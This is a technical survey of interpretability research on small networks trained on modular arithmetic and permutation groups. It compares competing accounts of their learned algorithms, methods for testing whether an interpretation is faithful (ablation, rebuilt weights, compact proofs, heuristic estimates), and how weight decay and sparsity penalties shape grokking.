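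Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn representations, which assign a matrix to each group element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. To combine a and b, the network would multiply their matrices, then multiply the result by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix. The candidate's score is the sum of the final matrix's diagonal entries, which is largest when that matrix is the identity, as it always is for the correct answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock algorithm is a special case.

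Their main network, which had one hidden layer and no attention, used two representations of S₅. One uses 4 × 4 matrices, and the other assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Scores from these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. In the neurons for the 4 × 4 representation, only 11.3% of the variance came from the matrix of the combined permutation. Removing that part nonetheless raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, while removing the parts that depended on a or b alone made no difference.

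Chughtai and colleagues found the same pattern in seven groups, but the choice of representations varied between training runs. They call this weak universality, meaning that networks share general principles but not specific components.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the representation by 1 and −1. They concluded that the neurons detect cosets, which for S₅ include sets such as all the permutations that move object 5 to place 1. One of their examples shows how a neuron can do this. Suppose that the first permutation moves object 5 to place i, and the second moves whatever is in place j to place 1. The neuron's two inputs depend only on i and j:

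| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the first permutation, if i is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Input from the second permutation, if j is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The inputs cancel exactly when i = j, which is when the combined permutation moves object 5 to place 1. ReLU also outputs zero when the total is negative, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. If either neuron is active, object 5 has not gone to place 1, and the network can lower the logits of every permutation that puts it there. Doing this for all 25 pairs of objects and places leaves only the correct permutation.

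In 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆, more than 99% of neurons showed some concentration on cosets. In most of these neurons, the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total. Replacing ReLU with an absolute value kept accuracy at 100% and lowered the loss, as one would expect if all that matters is whether the input is zero.

The two accounts are compatible. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) noticed that the 4 × 4 matrices of S₅ permute five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Projecting these points onto a line gives five numbers, such as the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the example above. A neuron that uses these numbers is constant on cosets and belongs to a single representation. Wu and colleagues prove that any function with both properties has this form.

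Their account also explains why networks learn the second representation of S₅ with 4 × 4 matrices less often than the first, which neither earlier account did. The smallest set of points that the second representation's matrices shuffle has ten members instead of five. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of points, so it takes 100 neurons instead of 25.

The same count may explain why modular addition with a prime modulus looks much more approximate. Apart from the centre of the circle, the smallest set of points that rotations through multiples of 1/113 of a turn can permute has 113 points. A complete circuit would need 113², or 12,769, neurons for each frequency, but the whole network has 512. The network can therefore use only a sample of phases, which leads to the numerical integration that Yip and colleagues described.

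An ideal circuit of the kind Wu and colleagues describe respects the symmetry of the group. Its logits depend only on how a candidate differs from the correct answer, not on which pair of inputs produced that answer. In modular addition, the logits would depend only on a + b − c, as they do in the Clock algorithm. The Pizza algorithm breaks the symmetry because its logits also depend on a − b. The networks trained on S₅ have this symmetry only approximately.

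Wu and colleagues say they understand only about half of their 100 networks, those for which their account yields a proof of high accuracy. In some of the rest, different neurons project the points onto different lines. Others have no neuron for some pairs of points, and the researchers speculate that these networks replace the exact sum with something like an integral. Networks of the same size, trained on the same task, may therefore differ in how close they come to a discrete procedure.

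McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets. Their experiments cover only modular addition, and they rely on Stander and colleagues' work for permutations. Wu and colleagues found cosets in all the networks they examined, which partly supports the conjecture, but they also showed that cosets alone do not explain how the neurons work together.

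### Multiplication and pseudo-random numbers

Exact cosets can appear even when the modulus is prime, if the operation is not addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* examines a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. As in the earlier example modulo 5, multiplication amounts to adding exponents. Here the numbers are written as powers of 3, and their exponents are added modulo 112, which is not prime (112 = 16 × 7).

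When the numbers were ordered by their exponents, 496 of the 512 neurons each had more than 85% of their variation at a single frequency. In the usual order, no neuron had most of its variation at one frequency. The embedding used four frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56). The mechanism appeared for ten primes from 59 to 113, and in about 80% of training runs for 113.

Three of the four frequencies share a factor with 112 and therefore give exact cosets:

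| Frequency | Positions on the circle | Numbers in each position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 2 |
| 8 | 14 | 8 |
| 47 | 112 | 1 |
| 56 | 2 | 56 |

Frequency 56 separates even exponents from odd ones, so it distinguishes perfect squares modulo 113 from all other numbers. But this doesn't show that the network prefers exact cosets, because 32 of the 56 available frequencies share a factor with 112, and four chosen at random would include two or three of them on average.

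Remainders play a clearer role in transformers that predict pseudo-random numbers. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (Tao, Doshi and colleagues, 2025) uses a common type of generator that multiplies the previous number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder modulo m. The transformer is given the beginning of a sequence, but not the constants, and has to continue it. When m is 2,048, or 2¹¹, the numbers have eleven binary digits. In the test sequences, the last digit repeats every two steps, the last two digits every four steps, the last three every eight, and so on.

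A transformer with one layer and one attention head learned to use this pattern. The main direction of variation in its embedding separated even numbers from odd ones, and the next two grouped numbers by their remainder after division by 4. The head attended back by the largest available power of two, which let the network copy the digits that had not changed, so accuracy jumped at positions 2, 4, 8 and so on. When Tao and colleagues kept only the strongest attention link at each position, the network could still copy the low digits but could no longer predict the high ones.

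In a harder version, a four-layer transformer had to handle moduli it had never seen in training. Different attention heads in its first layer grouped numbers by different remainders. For m = 2,352, which is 2⁴ × 3 × 7², Tao and colleagues overwrote the output of a head that grouped numbers by their remainder after division by 14. The network could no longer predict the digits related to 7 at all, while its predictions for those related to 2 and 3 got worse but stayed above chance. This method is much closer to the original Chinese Remainder Theorem than anything in the networks for addition modulo a prime, because the network represents a number by its remainders and uses them separately.

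Even here, the computation is partly approximate. In the one-layer network, each MLP neuron responded to a periodic set of numbers, and only the sum of many of these patterns gave the correct answer. The four-layer network also had to estimate the modulus, which one head did by attending to the largest numbers so far. In one case the estimate was 2,033 when the true modulus was 2,048. Tao and colleagues suggest that the exact remainders could correct this error. If the network has already determined that the modulus is a multiple of 32, it could divide 2,033 by 32 to get about 63.5, then round up to 64, which gives 2,048. They have not yet worked out how the network computes the higher digits, so this correction remains a hypothesis.

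## How to tell whether an interpretation is true of the network

The disputes over Clock and Pizza, and over matrices and cosets, arose because each side had evidence that its account fitted the networks. An interpretation is faithful to the extent that it describes the computation a network performs, and not only its outputs. Researchers test faithfulness in several ways, some much more demanding than others. No test gives a simple yes or no to whether a network runs a particular algorithm, because a trained network nearly always differs a little from the ideal version. It is more useful to ask how large the difference is and whether it could change an answer.

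### Comparing outputs, explaining variance and removing parts

The weakest test is to compare the network's answers with those the interpretation predicts, and a match rules out only procedures that get sums wrong. A more informative test is to compare all the logits and calculate how much of their variance a formula explains, as Zhong and colleagues did for the Clock and Pizza algorithms.

Variance explained is an average, so it can be high even when a formula makes a few large errors. It is also a poor guide to which part of a signal the network relies on. In Chughtai and colleagues' permutation network, for example, the part of the neurons' output that produced the answers was only a small share of the variance, so a formula could have explained most of the variance and missed that part.

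Ablation tests an interpretation directly. The network should still work when researchers remove what the interpretation treats as irrelevant, and fail when they remove what it treats as essential. However, a false interpretation can pass this test. Stander and colleagues supported their coset account with a series of such interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results still favored it. They conclude that these interventions can provide strong evidence against an interpretation but only weaker evidence for it.

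The result also depends on how researchers remove a part. They can overwrite it with zeros, with its average value or with its value on another input. According to *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a survey by Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to such apparently minor choices. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which the result depends on whether researchers corrupt components in a normal run or restore them in a corrupted one. Suppose a network gives the right output only if two components both work. Corrupting either one breaks the output, so this test finds both. Restoring one at a time finds neither, because the other is still broken. If either component is enough by itself, restoring finds both and corrupting finds neither.

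*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* tries to make the standard explicit with a set of axioms, which it applies to the transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues. The axioms require an interpretation to approximately capture the network's computation, both overall and part by part. Under these axioms, an interpretation can be valid even if the network only approximates the algorithm that the interpretation describes.

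### Replacing the learned weights with a formula

A more demanding test is to replace the learned weights with weights computed from the interpretation's formula and check whether the network still works. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) applied this test to networks that had failed to learn addition.

Swaroop trained the networks on 30% of the addition table modulo 97. They had 256 ReLU neurons, no attention and separate weights for a and b. In most neurons the input weights followed a square wave instead of a cosine. They stayed near one positive value for half of each cycle and near one negative value for the other half, with intermediate values only around the switch. The output phase was almost exactly the sum of the two input phases.

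Square waves make each neuron close to a logic gate. If every input weight is 1 or −1, a neuron without a bias receives 2, 0 or −2, and ReLU passes on only the 2, so the neuron is on exactly when a and b both fall in the positive half of its waves. The network's answer still comes from averaging many such neurons. Swaroop calculated that with random phases, a neuron adds 0.20 to the correct answer's logit on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.68, so a single neuron is very unreliable. Networks that Swaroop built directly from the formula had an accuracy of 44% with 64 neurons, 98.5% with 256 and almost exactly 100% with 512. Because its error shrinks as neurons are added, the network as a whole behaves like a numerical approximation, even though its neurons are nearly discrete.

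Swaroop also trained networks with label noise, replacing some of the answers in the training data with random wrong ones. A network can fit such data by memorising the wrong answers along with the right ones, but it generalises poorly. With 30% of the answers replaced, average accuracy on unseen sums was 0.40%, below the 1% expected from guessing.

Swaroop then took four numbers from each neuron, its frequency and its three phases, and discarded the rest. The rebuilt networks had input and output waves of height 1 and no biases. These are their accuracies on unseen sums, with cosine waves for the output weights:

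| Corrupted labels | Trained network | Rebuilt, square input waves | Rebuilt, cosine input waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.92% | 99.96% |
| 10% | 55.18% | 99.45% | 99.37% |
| 20% | 5.23% | 98.47% | 98.15% |
| 30% | 0.40% | 95.82% | 94.32% |

When Swaroop applied the same procedure to random weights, accuracy was about 1%, so the formula alone cannot account for these results, and the useful phases must have come from training. The procedure also failed on networks that used tanh instead of ReLU. These networks reached 99.6% accuracy, but the rebuilt versions reached only 0.8%, because many of the networks' output phases were half a turn from the sum of the input phases.

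Rebuilding the networks with square waves also worked early in training. When the networks trained without label noise had just memorised their training sums, they got essentially every unseen sum wrong, but the rebuilt versions got 85% right. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm already in the weights.

A formula that outperforms a network by so much probably doesn't describe it, though. At 30% noise, the rebuilt network must disagree with the trained one on at least 95% of unseen sums, so the formula wrongly predicts the trained network's answer to almost all of them. It is better seen as a description of one component of the weights, whose effect the rest of the network overwhelms. Without noise, the two networks agree at least 99.9% of the time, so the formula describes the whole network well. Even then, accuracy doesn't reveal the shape of the waves, since cosine inputs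 did slightly better than square ones even though the learned weights were square.

A better standard is whether the interpretation predicts the network's mistakes. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes an example. One network has ten weights and decides which of two numbers is the second-largest. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC traced these errors to pairs of coefficients that should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,000, and used the mismatch to calculate an error rate almost identical to the observed one. Setting the coefficients equal by hand produces a network that is never wrong, so the mismatch accounts for the gap between the trained network and the ideal one.

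ARC could not do the same for a network with 432 weights, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC's researchers understood some of the neurons well enough to design a network that reached 99%. But their design needs 22 hidden neurons, compared with 16 in the trained network, and most of the trained neurons have no known counterpart in the design. ARC considers its explanation of the trained network incomplete.

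### Turning an interpretation into a proof

Running a network on every input proves how accurate it is without requiring any understanding of how it works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) argues that a correct interpretation should make a much shorter proof possible.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 transformers trained from different random seeds on Max-of-K, the task of naming the largest of K numbers. Each has one attention head and no MLP layer. With K = 4 and numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible sequences, and average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so in the sequence 40, 40, 40, 41 the last number gets about 53%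 of the attention. An exact algorithm would copy only the largest number, whereas the network copies a blend weighted by attention. The largest number usually still gets the highest logit, so the network usually gives the same answer as the exact algorithm.

Each proof combines a program that calculates a lower bound on accuracy from a network's weights with a mathematical argument that the program never overstates any network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues compare such a proof to an especially harsh ablation, which sets everything the interpretation leaves unexplained to its most damaging values. If the network still gets an input right, the unexplained parts cannot matter for that input.

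"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" presents 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on the accuracy of a small transformer that finds the largest number in a sequence. One is brute force, which checks every sequence. Another, the cubic proof, relies on attention producing a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simplified sequences, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must be right on sequences that mix them. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens instead of the fourth power. The other 100 strategies give even shorter proofs, for example by grouping all numbers well below the largest and assuming the worst about the group.

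| Proof | Arithmetic operations (approximate) | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with attention scores and the direct path also simplified | 2 million | 28.3% |

Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees, but the strength of a guarantee also depends on the quality of the interpretation. Some proof strategies treat the attention scores as a single pattern that depends only on the size of the attended number. Proofs of the same type tended to give tighter guarantees for networks whose scores were closer to that pattern. The prover's skill also affects the guarantee. Without one algebraic trick, the sub-cubic guarantee falls from 70% to 35%, even with the same interpretation.

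The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each of which is a simple pattern plus a small remainder that looks random. The remainders mostly cancel in the full product. A short proof avoids calculating that product, so it has to allow for the worst possible combination of remainders, which makes its error bound orders of magnitude too large. For example, the sum of a hundred independent errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, is typically about 0.1, but a bound based only on their sizes is 1. The integration bounds of Yip and colleagues are loose for a similar reason.

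Wu and colleagues extended the method to their 100 networks trained on the permutation group S₅. Their program constructs an ideal network from the interpretation, finds its margin and calculates an upper bound on how far the trained network's logits can be from the ideal ones. As in the half-margin argument, the program counts the trained network's answer for a pair of permutations as proven correct if the margin is larger than the possible error. Because the ideal network is symmetric, its margin is the same for every pair, so running it on one pair is enough to find the margin.

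The calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, about a third of the 2.20 seconds for brute force. The saving should be greater for larger groups, because brute-force time grows with an extra power of the group's size. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. A similar program based only on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues point out that the coset account requires a neuron's two inputs to cancel in certain cases but does not specify how large their sum should be in the others.

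They treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an interpretation but do not treat a poor one as strong evidence against it, since the proof may be too pessimistic. This makes proof a good complement to ablation, which is better at refuting interpretations. A tight proof also resolves whether a network runs an algorithm or approximates it, by showing that, on the inputs it covers, the network approximates the ideal algorithm with an error too small to change the answer.

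### ARC's case for estimates

ARC funded the work of Gross and colleagues but doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the standard of proof is too strict, because a proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between parts of a network, including accidental ones. Proving that a pattern is absent is very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though nearly everyone believes it.

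ARC therefore proposes heuristic explanations, which assume there is no further structure until someone points it out. They give a best estimate instead of a guaranteed bound, and new evidence can overturn them. For the Max-of-K network, ARC's heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs did.

To compare explanations, ARC counts how many bits of surprise they leave, a method it calls surprise accounting. The total is the surprise of the coincidences an explanation relies on, plus the surprise of the behaviour once the explanation is known. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs, which outputs "true" for all 256 combinations:

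| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR, which is true three quarters of the time | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

This method can also score explanations that hold only approximately. Without an explanation, perfect addition modulo 113 leaves about 87,000 bits of surprise, roughly the size of the full lookup table. Suppose a wave-based explanation needs each of 512 neurons to have an output phase within 1% of a turn of the predicted value. Each match has a one in fifty chance of happening by accident, so together they add about 2,900 bits. Other parts of the explanation would add more, but the total could still be far smaller than the lookup table, even if no phase matched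 exactly.

A heuristic explanation that overlooks some structure can give a badly wrong estimate without warning, whereas a valid proof can be uninformative but cannot overstate a network's accuracy. Good estimates are also hard to get, as ARC's own results show. In *AlgZoo*, the largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC has since developed a method that estimates the average output of MLPs more efficiently than running them on random samples, but this advantage holds on average over random weights. ARC acknowledges that it has no fully understood, non-trivial example of using learned structure to improve such estimates. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still presents matching the accuracy of sampling on tiny trained networks as a difficult target.

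### Can several interpretations be true at once?

More than one explanation can pass these tests, which makes their results harder to interpret. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 different subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates.

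They also worked in the opposite direction. They started with two candidate algorithms and looked for sets of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as one algorithm's variables would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Real-valued activations are one source of this ambiguity. A neuron with two inputs might have an activation of 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of them are true. To treat it as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a cut-off. The neuron is an OR gate if only 0 counts as false, and an AND gate if only 2 counts as true. Both descriptions are discrete and consistent with the network.

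As the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the interpretations to one. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states, including those outside the chosen circuit. They also consider the view that several explanations are acceptable if they all help people predict and control the network.

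The best accounts of modular addition already cover most of the weights and predict the sizes of the logits, so they probably have fewer rival explanations than a choice of logic gates does. But researchers have disputed even these accounts. *How a network learns a finite group* warns that if researchers cannot choose between incompatible explanations on such a simple task, claims about larger models are less well supported than they seem. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* gives more reason for optimism, because it treats Clock and Pizza as forms of one mechanism.

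The evidence from language models is mixed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that structurally different circuits could carry out the same computation. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, by contrast, circuits found with different but defensible methods were not interchangeable.

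Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a more basic objection, which concerns causal abstraction. In this framework, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's internal state has the same effect as changing the algorithm's variables, given a map that translates between the two. They prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof makes fairly mild assumptions, chiefly that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still produce every output. Under these conditions, the map can do the algorithm's computation itself by recovering the input from the network's state and writing back whatever state gives the desired output.

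An algorithm can match a network perfectly even if the network does not solve the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the model has to name the recipient. With a complex enough map between algorithm and network, they matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to language models with random, untrained weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was trained. Restricting the map therefore restores some of the test's value, but there is no agreed principle for deciding how complex the map may be.

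Much of the evidence for the Clock algorithm holds up against this objection, because Nanda and colleagues needed only weighted sums of neurons to find its waves. A symbolic interpretation is more vulnerable, since a map that rounds every angle to the nearest of 113 places will produce 113 discrete states whether or not the network has them. Comparing the logits for pairs such as 2 + 3 and 112 + 6 directly is safer because it requires no map and leaves any differences visible.

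In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an interpretation without first specifying what it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test for this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether a variant's internal activations are more similar to those of its original than to those of the other network. A score of 1 means the two networks cannot be told apart this way, and 0 means they always can.

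They tried the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions in RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Four sorted the list and two counted its entries. They converted the programs into transformers and produced 100 variants of each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the method can detect partial similarity as well as equivalence.

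This kind of graded comparison would suit the dispute over Clock and Pizza, but Sun and Toneva did not test networks trained on modular addition. Their method measures similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into the other's, so it could miss a shared algorithm that the two networks encode in ways no linear transformation can relate.

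## How weight decay and sparsity penalties shape the learned arithmetic

A network with far more weights than training sums can fit those sums in many ways. The solution it learns depends partly on the loss and partly on a penalty on the weights, which is lower for some solutions than for others. The penalty therefore affects how tidy the network's arithmetic looks, and how far researchers can generalise from it to networks trained differently.

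### Three penalties

With a penalty, training minimises

loss + β · R(w),

where w stands for the weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and β sets the penalty's strength. There are three common choices for R:

- Squared weights (L2): R(w) = Σ wᵢ²
- Absolute values (L1): R(w) = Σ |wᵢ|
- Number of nonzero weights (L0): R(w) = the number of i for which wᵢ ≠ 0

In plain gradient descent, the L2 penalty shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion at each step, hence the name weight decay. Nanda and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which applies this shrinkage separately from the loss. With their settings, each step removed 0.1% of every weight. L0, the number of nonzero weights, is the most direct measure of sparsity. Gradient descent cannot use it because a small change to a nonzero weight leaves the count the same, so L1 is usually used instead.

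Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and fits its data whenever 2u + v = 2. Here are three of the possible solutions:

| u | v | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Of all the solutions, the first has the smallest sum of squares, so weight decay favors it and keeps both weights. The second has the smallest sum of absolute values, so L1 favors it and sets v to exactly zero. The L0 penalty is the same for the last two solutions.

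The difference comes from how strongly each penalty pulls on a small weight. L2 pulls with strength 2β times the weight's size, so its pull fades as the weight approaches zero, and even a slight benefit to the loss can keep the weight from reaching zero. L1 pulls with strength β however small the weight is. In practice, a useless weight disappears under either penalty. With the settings of Nanda and colleagues, weight decay would shrink it to about 0.005% of its original size after 10,000 steps.

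### Sparse in which basis?

Whether a list of numbers is sparse depends on its basis, the set of building blocks used to write it. The ordinary basis has one spike for each position in the list, and the Fourier basis is made of waves. A cosine over the integers 0 to 112 can be written with one number in the Fourier basis but needs 113 in the ordinary basis. A spike is sparse only in the ordinary basis.

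To compare the penalties, scale the Fourier coefficients so that their squares add up to the same total as the squares of the original list:

| | Sum of squares, either basis | L1, ordinary basis | L1, Fourier basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cosine of height 1 | 56.5 | 71.9 | 7.5 |
| A spike of height 7.5 at 0 | 56.5 | 7.5 | 56.7 |

In the ordinary basis, the L1 penalty is almost ten times as large for the wave as for the spike. In the Fourier basis, the wave's penalty is much smaller. The sum of squares is the same for both, so weight decay penalizes waves and spikes equally in any single list of weights. Any tendency toward waves must come from how weight decay interacts with the task and the rest of the network.

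### From memorising to waves

Nanda and colleagues tracked this interaction with two modified losses. The restricted loss is computed from only the five frequencies that the fully trained network uses, and the excluded loss from everything except those five. They measured the excluded loss on the training sums, where it would stay low if the network had memorised the answers.

| Phase | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen sums |
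|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The network builds most of its wave-based circuit before its accuracy on unseen sums jumps. During circuit formation, it gradually starts using waves for the training sums too, but remnants of memorisation still cause errors on unseen ones. The sum of squared weights falls during this phase, then drops sharply during cleanup, when the remnants disappear and a few frequencies come to dominate the embedding.

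Nanda and colleagues suggest that weight decay drives the change from memorising to the wave-based method because the penalty for memorising grows with every additional training sum, while the penalty for the wave-based method stays about the same. Their experiments with other moduli fit this explanation. With p = 53, 30% of the table is only about 840 sums, and networks never generalised with the usual weight decay but did when it was five times as strong. With p = 401, the same share is about 48,000 sums, and networks generalised immediately. In a typical run with p = 113 and no weight decay, the excluded loss never rose, so the wave-based circuit apparently never formed.

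He and colleagues divide training into memorisation and two stages of generalisation, and credit weight decay with pruning leftover components. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) tracks the strength of every frequency in the embedding during training with strong weight decay. A few frequencies remain strong, while the rest fade almost to zero. These few tend to be the ones that were strongest in the random starting weights, which helps explain why different runs end up with different frequencies.

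### The strength of the penalty

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, explain why a weaker penalty leads to a longer delay. At first the loss drives most of the weight updates, and the network fits its training data without moving far from its starting weights. Once the loss is nearly flat, the penalty drives most of the updates. Each step then moves the weights by an amount proportional to the learning rate times the penalty's strength, β, so the number of steps needed is inversely proportional to that product, and halving β should double the delay.

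Manir and Rupa varied weight decay in networks without attention that added modulo 97, and their results follow this rule closely:

| Weight decay | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that grokked | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Average delay in steps | – | 388,000 | 220,000 | 45,333 | 25,333 | – |

Raising the penalty tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, shortened the delay by a factor of 8.7. At 0.002, the networks could not even fit their training data.

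The results for transformers were less regular. The average delay fell from about 203,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.1 to 35,000 at 0.5, then rose and fell at higher values. Manir and Rupa chose 5 as the best value because three runs there averaged 24,000 steps, but five runs averaged 50,800, the same as five runs at 1. Random variation between runs probably matters more than the strength of the penalty in this range. With five runs each at the chosen settings, transformers took 1.9 times as long to grok as networks without attention.

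Weight decay might work by bringing the weights down to some critical size. Manir and Rupa found that five networks of the same width had similar average weight sizes when they grokked, though they ran each only once. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested this idea directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* by measuring the weight norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights. For p = 59, the norm at grokking was between 54.8 and 56.4, whether the network trained on 30% or 65% of the table.

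They then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. Networks grokked at each of these values, so grokking did not require one particular norm, but the delay before it grew in proportion to e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the fixed norm divided by the norm at which the network would normally grok. A norm 10% higher therefore roughly doubles the delay. Rescaling the weights just once had little effect, because training soon restored the usual norm. In a transformer without layer normalisation, an operation that rescales activations, the exponent was about twice as large.

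The wave-based solution therefore does not depend on small weights. In these networks, the weight norm mainly determines how long training takes to reach that solution.

### Penalties other than weight decay

Notsawo and colleagues trained attention-free networks on 40% of the addition table modulo 97 with an L2 penalty, an L1 penalty in the ordinary basis, or a nuclear norm penalty, which favours weight matrices that can be written as a sum of a few simple patterns. Networks grokked with all three. With L1, the L2 norm of the weights increased while accuracy on unseen sums improved, so grokking does not require the weight norm to fall.

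Nanda and colleagues had less success with L1. They trained their transformer three times at each penalty strength of 1, 10 and 100, and no run grokked. They suggested that L1 concentrates the computation in a few neurons, whereas the wave-based method has to spread it over many. This would fit the comparison of the wave with the spike, but Notsawo and colleagues showed that ordinary L1 does not always prevent generalisation. The strength of the penalty could also explain the difference, because the theory of Notsawo and colleagues applies only to weak penalties, and a strong one can keep a network from fitting its training data.

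Nanda and colleagues also replaced weight decay with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. At a dropout rate of 50%, networks answered more than 99.95% of unseen sums correctly, but they used five to seven frequencies, and their embeddings were much less sparse in the Fourier basis. The researchers suspect that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of its computation and that these networks needed longer training. Networks with almost the same accuracy can therefore differ in how neatly their arithmetic separates into a few waves.

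### Penalising frequencies directly

Since the successful networks use waves, researchers can apply the L1 penalty directly to the waves' coefficients. Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani did this for the embedding and the unembedding (the matrix that produces the logits) in *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper. Their networks trained without the long delay of grokking and up to three times faster.

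In networks trained on several operations at once, addition and subtraction shared the same frequencies. Addition and multiplication used different frequencies, but these were mixed in the same embedding coordinates, which made it harder to change one operation without disturbing the other. Applying the Fourier penalty to groups of coordinates separated the two sets of frequencies.

Earlier studies had already found waves in networks trained on modular addition, and this penalty discourages each additional wave. If the trained network uses only a few frequencies, the penalty is enough to explain why, so the result is weaker evidence about what the network would have learned without it. The faster training is more informative, because the penalty does not specify how the MLP layer should combine the waves. A good control would be an equally strong L1 penalty in a randomly rotated basis, which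 should not speed up training if the benefit comes specifically from penalizing waves.

The choice of basis also matters when researchers measure sparsity rather than penalize it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a few dominate. For the transformer trained to multiply modulo 113, the embedding's coefficient was 0.07 in the usual Fourier basis, which takes the numbers in their usual order, and 0.58 in a basis of waves over the exponents. A sparsity penalty in the usual basis would have worked against the waves over exponents the network learned.

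### Why weight decay alone can produce few frequencies

Defenders of the wave-based interpretation can reply that networks also settle on a few frequencies when weight decay is the only penalty. Nanda and colleagues varied the amount of training data, the modulus and the number of layers, and every transformer that generalised with weight decay used two to five frequencies. In a transformer that Manir and Rupa examined, five frequencies held 98.5% of the embedding's energy (the sum of its squared Fourier coefficients). They would have held about 10% if all frequencies had been equally strong. One of the five was frequency 0, which is constant and so doesn't help tell numbers apart. In two networks without attention, the top five held about 75%.

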